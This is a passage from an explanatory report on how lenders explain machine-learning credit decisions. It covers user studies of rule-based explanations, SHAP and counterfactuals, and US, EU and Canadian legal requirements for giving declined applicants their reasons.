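| Rejection that ignores a relevant feature | 51% | 36% | 31% |

Reading the rule made no difference when the decision was right and made people worse at spotting all three errors. The largest drop, 12 percentage points, was in the case of an applicant who earned £180,000 and used 11% of their credit limit, but was wrongly rejected for having one debt collection account. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the rule, which described the algorithm perfectly, as rejecting anyone with more than 0.5 such accounts in the past 24 months.

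Belton and colleagues suggest that readers who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule makes sense. The experiment was not designed to test this, but the results are consistent with it. The rule did little harm when the error was wrong data, which readers could find by comparing the explanation with the profile. The other two errors were in the algorithm's logic, which readers had to judge for themselves.

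These two errors are also more debatable than the wrong data. Belton and colleagues called a rejection wrong if their own model, built on credit file data, predicted that the applicant would not miss a payment. But a participant could reasonably think that a recent debt collection account was enough to refuse a card. The 59% is therefore hard to interpret on its own, though the groups can still be compared because everyone judged the same cases. The rules also came from a simple decision tree, and the readers were consumers. A validator whose job is to look for unsound rules might do better.

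The comprehension results depended on the question. In the control group, 67% correctly identified the most important feature, and the other three groups each scored 16 to 18 points higher. But only 46% of the control group understood that the algorithm's role was to flag risky applications for a person to review, and the group with the rule scored 12 points lower, probably because the rule ended with "then Reject the application", although the letter said that the tool never rejected anyone on its own.

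Belton and colleagues describe the third question as being about the effect of debt collection accounts, but its wording in the FCA annex is about annual income. Participants were shown a rejection based only on debt collection accounts. If the annex is right, three of the four groups had an explanation that did not mention income, so their correct answers, at around 86%, mostly reflect common sense.

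### Length, new concepts and repetition

The rules in the FCA experiment were short, but extracted rule sets are often longer. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured what makes a rule set slow to use. They wrote rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants did three tasks: working out the system's recommendation, checking a given recommendation, and deciding whether changing one input would change the answer.

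The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time for a correct answer, in both settings.

| Change | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line in the rule set | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts defined separately by name, not written out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

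The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. New concepts slowed people the most. A lender might tidy its rules by defining "thin file" as fewer than three accounts and under two years of credit history, then using that term in several of them, but people in the experiment were faster when the conditions were written out in full each time. Lage and colleagues suspect that named concepts made the rules harder to scan.

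Going from two lines to ten added only about nine seconds, and accuracy did not clearly fall. That doesn't fit well with the rule of thumb that people can follow only about seven rules at once. But the analysis included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. Some of them were rushing to get paid, but others may have found the rules too hard, so the results may understate the difficulty for customers who receive a lender's letter, who aren't screened in this way.

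Questions about a change in the inputs were the hardest. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering them correctly were less than a quarter of the odds of working out the recommendation correctly, and answers took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Declined applicants usually have this kind of question, such as whether paying down a card would have helped, so the lender should probably give them the answer rather than leave them to work it out from the rules.

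The format of the rules matters too. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules for credit scoring. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, like the table of 27 cells for the three-tree forest. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them. Huysmans and colleagues also found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. The alien experiments may have differed because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first, so any difficulty would show up as extra time.

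### When longer rules seem more convincing

People don't always prefer short rules, even if short rules are quicker to use. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people online. In the main experiment, participants chose the more plausible of two rules that differed in length but covered a similar number of cases. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and films.

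They measured the link between length and plausibility with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship. People did not favour shorter rules on any of the four topics. Longer rules seemed more plausible for mushrooms (τ = 0.37) and cities (0.20), and length made no difference for traffic (0.05) or films (−0.01).

Part of the preference came from misreading the word "and". In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other, so a reader may think that each extra condition adds cases instead of removing them. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a quiz that tested whether people understood "and" in the logical sense. The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the cities and from 13% to 44% for the mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for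 cities (τ = −0.03) and shrank for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). A customer who reads "we decline applicants with high utilisation and a missed payment" could likewise conclude that a missed payment alone is enough to be declined.

In another experiment, participants also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They found rules with higher precision more plausible (τ = 0.24), but not rules with higher coverage (τ = −0.08). In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). The first percentage is far more reliable. In lending, a rule based on five borrowers who all defaulted would look better to most readers than one based on 500 borrowers, 400 of whom defaulted.

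Familiarity with the subject may also change how much detail people want. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject and harder when they didn't. In another study, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. Most of the Maltese loan officers also wanted more features in their explanations. If a bank cuts its rules to three conditions for customers, its own staff may want more detail.

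### Who measured what

| Study | Readers | Preference | Comprehension | Detecting model errors | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cau and Spano | 288 online participants | Ratings and comments | Not tested | Agreement with wrong predictions | Accept or reject, compared with the recorded outcome |
| Belton and colleagues | 8,860 UK adults | Ratings | Three questions | Challenges to three wrongful rejections | Not tested |
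| Demajo and colleagues | 7 loan or risk officers | Ratings and interviews | Working out the model's prediction | Not tested | Accept or reject, compared only with the model |
| Lage and colleagues | 367 online participants | Ratings of difficulty | Applying the rules | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | 390 online participants | Choice between two rules | Quiz on the meaning of "and" | Not tested | Not tested |

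Most of the favourable results are for preference and comprehension. The studies that tested readers on wrong predictions or wrongful rejections found that rules made no detectable difference or made things worse. The rules in the five studies came from sampling, a surrogate, a single tree, a separate rule-learning program or the researchers themselves, and none were read directly from the trees of a forest. Exact rules would remove errors in the explanation, but they wouldn't necessarily help a reader notice an error in the model.

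### Trusting an explanation too much

A misleading explanation can also make people trust a model they should reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this with a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. Their rule-based explanations left out both features and used correlated ones instead. The explanations matched the model's decisions closely, and readers trusted the biased model more after seeing them. Lenders face the same risk, as when the income rule imitated a forest based on loan size.

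People can be confident without good reason even when the explanation is accurate. In the FCA experiment, the group that saw the rule was worst at disagreeing with wrong decisions, yet about 76% of them felt confident that they could do so, compared with 72% of the control group. The share who thought they had enough information rose from 62% to 78%. Cau and Spano cite Xuan and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that explanations people considered easy to understand were also more misleading.

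Readers may also pay more attention to a model's confidence than to its reasons. In the loan experiment, the odds that participants agreed with the forest were about 3.4 times as high when it showed high confidence. Cau and Spano had deliberately chosen applications for which two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, and three of the four low-confidence ones. When confidence was high, participants ranked information about the forest's prediction as more important than the explanation.

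Participants also had little time for explanations. The study took 18 minutes on average, including the instructions and questionnaires, so they averaged at most about 67 seconds on each of the 16 applications. In that time they had to read 11 features, a prediction, two percentages and, in four of the groups, an explanation. A complaints handler with many cases may not have much more time.

### Explanations rewritten by language models

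Language models can turn a list of conditions or feature contributions into a short letter. Martens and colleagues (2023) measured readers' preferences for stories that a language model had written from Shapley values, and more than 90% of the general readers they surveyed found the stories convincing. Zytek and colleagues (2024) used one language model to write such narratives and another to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives scored well, especially when the first model was given a few examples written by people. But the grader compares each narrative with the explanation it came from, so if the explanation misrepresents the model being explained, an accurate narrative will too.

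XtracTree's list for a single client shows how this could go wrong, because it did not indicate that the client's seven accounts with a balance had lowered the risk. A language model asked to explain a decline from that list could easily write, plausibly but wrongly, that the client had too many such accounts. To catch such mistakes, a lender could give readers the letter, ask them whether a particular change would have led to an approval, and compare their answers with the forest's decision on the changed application.

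## What the law requires lenders to explain

An accurate decline letter can still fail to meet legal requirements if it is vague or too long to follow. Lenders also owe explanations to two audiences under different rules. Applicants can ask for the reasons for a single decision, while validators and supervisors need enough information to judge the whole model. A printout of every path rule might satisfy a validator but explain almost nothing to the applicant.

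### Reasons for declined applicants in the United States

In the US, the main duty to explain credit decisions comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the relevant text and official comments. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it declines, it must either give its specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

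The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed its qualifying score or didn't meet its internal policy. The comments add several points that matter for extracted rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason because the applicant might not see the connection with repayment. The comments give the age of a car as an example.
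- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

A lender can comply with US law by writing "card utilisation", with no threshold, so an extracted rule gives more detail than the law requires. The accuracy requirement is much stricter. The income rule that imitated a forest based on loan size had 97% fidelity, but it would be a false reason for every decline, because the forest never scored income. A lender that takes its reasons from a surrogate therefore has to check that the original model uses the features in those reasons, as well as that the predictions match.

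Extracted rules are also the wrong source of reasons for some declines. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer declines the application after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer declines, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. If a lender's policy excludes anyone with a bankruptcy, the lender must name the bankruptcy. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used, but those factors don't count as the lender's own reasons.

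The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for failing to identify the reasons for a credit decision. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau said the withdrawal was not necessarily final but decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Lawyers for borrowers may still cite them, and the National Consumer Law Center explains how (NCLC, 2025).

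The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models, so lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons. The bureau amended the regulation in 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that since 21 July the regulation no longer includes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. The comments on reasons, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, have not changed. A lender's reasons could therefore comply fully even if its model produced a gap in approval rates like the one Alcarva measured, and under the amended regulation the gap alone would no longer count against the lender.

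From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they used AI in a decision, show customers all the data that the AI used to decline them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A list of data may serve applicants better than a rule, though it doesn't explain the model. In the FCA experiment, the group that saw all the data was the best at spotting flawed logic.

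### The applicant's rights in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

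In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the features and their weights secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. An applicant who learns only that an external risk estimate was too low, as under the winning FICO rules, can therefore ask the company that produced the estimate to explain it.

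The ruling concerned a separate scoring company, but its reasoning also weakens the position of lenders that run their own models and have an employee approve the result. Some banks in the ECB workshops counted an employee's later explanation to the customer as human involvement. That seems hard to defend if the employee never had a real chance to decide differently.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could ask for a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a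 difference in her personal data would have changed the result.

A printout of 32,000 path rules would very probably fail the Court's test because it describes every step. The four rules for the three-tree forest would have a much better chance, especially if the lender gave the customer the one that applied to them and explained what change would have led to an approval. A surrogate is riskier because the Court asked for the principles *actually* applied, and a surrogate's rules misstate those principles for some applicants.

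The Court also ruled that a company wanting to protect its method as a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. The full set of path rules could serve there as evidence that the short explanation is true.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system also has the right to ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An extracted rule could supply the main elements, but the lender would still have to explain what any employee involved did.

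The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should check the amended text for the date that now applies.

### What validators and supervisors need

The AI Act also requires developers to make a credit model transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, and to design it so that staff can oversee it. Those staff should be able to understand the model's limits and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Extracted rules would help with interpretation, but the FCA results give reason to doubt that they would reduce over-reliance.

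US guidance is less demanding than it used to be. The guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical options for validators. Extracted rules are one such measure, but banks can choose another.

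The guidance excludes deterministic rule-based processes from its definition of a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. If a bank rewrites a forest as if-then rules, as the National Bank of Canada did, the guidance still seems to cover those rules, because their thresholds and probabilities come from statistical learning.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence", including in credit decisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' existing legal duties in place, but warns that opaque systems may make an outcome harder to explain. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's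 AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets thinks the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons.

Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of Guideline E-23, on model risk, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers machine-learning models, and expects institutions to scrutinise each model in proportion to its risk. It does not give applicants a right to reasons for a lender's decision.

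None of these texts requires path rules, but a complete list of them would help a validator with the work the texts describe. With the rules in a database, a validator could find every rule that uses a payment column, every threshold outside the range of past applicants and every leaf that rests on fewer than 30 loans. The validator could also look for splits where a better repayment record raises the predicted risk. A selection of ten rules would be no use for this, because selection tends to remove the odd rules.

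Validators need more than the printout, however. A forest's score is an average of hundreds of rules, so a strange rule may not change any decision, and rules that each look sensible may together produce a bad one. Under the US guidance, validators also compare a model's outputs with what borrowers did, which requires repayment records.

### From a rule to a reason

A rule and a reason for a decline are different things, and one obvious difficulty is that many rules in credit describe approvals. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* shows how to turn them round. The IBM researchers learned approval rules directly from the FICO home-equity data rather than extracting them from a forest. They left out the external risk estimate because it made the explanations opaque, and they replaced the learned thresholds with nearby round numbers. Their rules approve anyone who meets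 either of these descriptions:

- Revolving debt is at most 60% of the credit limit, more than 85% of accounts have never been delinquent, the average account is more than 48 months old, and there has been no delinquency in the past 12 months.
- Revolving debt is at most 40% of the credit limit, and there have been no credit inquiries in the past two years.

To be declined, an applicant must fail both descriptions. There are four ways to fail the longer one and two ways to fail the shorter one, which makes eight pairs:

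| Fails the longer description because | Debt above 40% | Inquiry in past two years |
|---|---|---|
| Debt above 60% | Debt above 60% is enough alone | Adds nothing, since debt above 60% is enough |
| 85% or fewer accounts never delinquent | Both needed | Both needed |
| Average account 48 months old or less | Both needed | Both needed |
| Delinquency in past 12 months | Both needed | Both needed |

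Debt above 60% is enough to fail both descriptions, so the two pairs in that row become one reason. That leaves seven reasons, each of which guarantees a decline but would not if any part were removed.

An applicant can match several of the seven. For example, someone with debt at 50% of the limit, 80% of accounts never delinquent, an average account age of 36 months, and no recent delinquencies or inquiries could be declined either for high debt plus past delinquencies or for high debt plus young accounts. The IBM researchers report only one reason, in a fixed order that puts delinquencies first. If the share of accounts never delinquent rose to 86%, the applicant would still be declined because the accounts were too young. Paying the debt down to 40% of the limit would lead to approval.

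Naming all three factors would be safer under Regulation B and would still keep the list under four. But the number of possible explanations grows quickly as letters include more failed conditions. The IBM researchers got more than 30 from the same two rules.

With a forest there is another difficulty, because some of the conditions on an applicant's path count in their favour, as the client's seven accounts did in XtracTree's list. The declined applicant in the three-tree example satisfied "M above 12" in tree C, and this reduced that tree's output from 0.35 to 0.15. A sound procedure for a forest would therefore have these steps:

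1. Find the rules for a decline that the applicant meets, and confirm with the forest that each one guarantees a decline.
2. Change each condition in turn, rerun the forest, and drop any condition that lowered the risk.
3. Look for other sufficient reasons, so that the letter doesn't omit a factor just because the search found a different one first.
4. Name the remaining factors in the terms that the model uses, with the most important first.

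The regulation doesn't define "most important" for a forest. The comments describe two acceptable methods, both for scorecards. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. The other compares them with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 105 and the applicant scores 75:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
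|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Time in job | 15 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 9 |

Utilisation is the main reason under one method and missed payments under the other. The law allows both methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results, so two lenders with the same scorecard can rank the reasons differently.

### Feature contributions

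A forest has no points for each factor. SHAP, the most common way of calculating Shapley values, fills this gap by dividing the difference between the applicant's prediction and a baseline among the features. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of default and the lender's cut-off is 12%:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation 50% or below | 5% | 9% |
| Utilisation above 50% | 13% | 40% |

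An applicant with high utilisation and a missed payment gets 40%, and a baseline applicant with neither gets 5%. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could change from the baseline to the applicant's values. High utilisation adds 8 percentage points if it changes first and 31 if it changes second, an average of 19.5. The missed payment adds 4 if it changes first and 27 if it changes second, an average of 15.5. The two averages add up to the full difference of 35 points.

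The rule "utilisation above 50%" guarantees a decline by itself, because the probability is 13% even without a missed payment. The missed payment raised the risk a great deal but did not change the outcome. A letter based only on the rule would leave out the missed payment, although either scorecard method would probably include it. A lender that relies on extracted rules alone therefore risks omitting a principal reason that Regulation B requires it to disclose.

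SHAP's own weakness is that its result depends on the baseline. If the lender compares this applicant with an approved one at 9% who also missed a payment, utilisation gets all 31 points and the missed payment gets none. Choosing a baseline is like choosing between the two scorecard methods, and a lender should choose once and keep to that choice.

Contributions can also change when the lender rebuilds the model. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, using the same settings and different random seeds. The models predicted about equally well, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked each model's features by total absolute SHAP value and found that the rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.98, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical.

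That figure overstates how stable the ranking was, because many of the 79 columns hardly mattered and stayed at the bottom. The column for an eight-month payment delay in April 2005, which only two accounts had, came last in all 100 models. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. The column for customers who used revolving credit in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

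The highest-ranked features matter more for a letter with at most four reasons. The credit limit and a two-month payment delay ranked in the top four in every model. The latest bill did so in 95 models, and the latest payment in 78. If a lender listed the top four features, its third and fourth reasons would depend partly on the random seed. The credit limit is also a circular reason, like Lending Club's grade, because the lender set it.

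Lin and Wang ranked features across all borrowers, so they did not test whether one applicant would get the same reasons from each model. All 100 models drew on the same accounts, which makes this a mild test, like the ten-fold tests of SIRUS. Lin and Wang recommend extra scrutiny before a lender uses an unstable feature in explanations to customers, which seems sensible. Adding up the contributions of the columns derived from each original feature might also steady the ranking, because the 79 columns came from only 23 features.

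### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual for the applicant at 40% is "with utilisation of 50% or below, you would have been approved", because the probability would fall to 9%. Removing only the missed payment would leave it at 13%, still above the cut-off. SHAP gave the two factors similar weights, but only lower utilisation could have changed the decision by itself.

The lender can confirm a counterfactual by running the model once on the changed application, whereas confirming a rule means checking everyone who meets it. A counterfactual is also close to what the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But it leaves out factors that the suggested change doesn't affect, so, like a rule, it could omit a principal reason. Some counterfactuals, such as being five years older, are useless as advice. Others hold only for the model in use at the time. If the lender rebuilds the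 model and the utilisation threshold moves from 50% to 48%, an applicant who paid down to exactly 50% will be declined again.

| Way of stating reasons | Accuracy to the model | Stability | Use to a declined applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Guaranteed for everyone who meets it | Several valid rules may apply; rebuilding can move thresholds | Gives thresholds, but another rule may still lead to a decline |
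| Selected or surrogate rule | Wrong for some applicants | Often changes with the sample | Easy to read, but can send the applicant the wrong way |
| SHAP contributions | Add up to the score; depend on the baseline | Steady for the strongest features, less so below them | Names the factors, with no threshold |
| Counterfactual | One run of the model confirms it | Can fail after a rebuild | Gives a change that would have worked |

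A lender can combine the methods in one letter. For the applicant at 40%, it could name utilisation and the missed payment as the principal reasons, and add that utilisation of 50% or below would have led to approval under the model in use on that date. The two factors are what Regulation B requires, and the added sentence gives the applicant the kind of information the Court of Justice had in mind.
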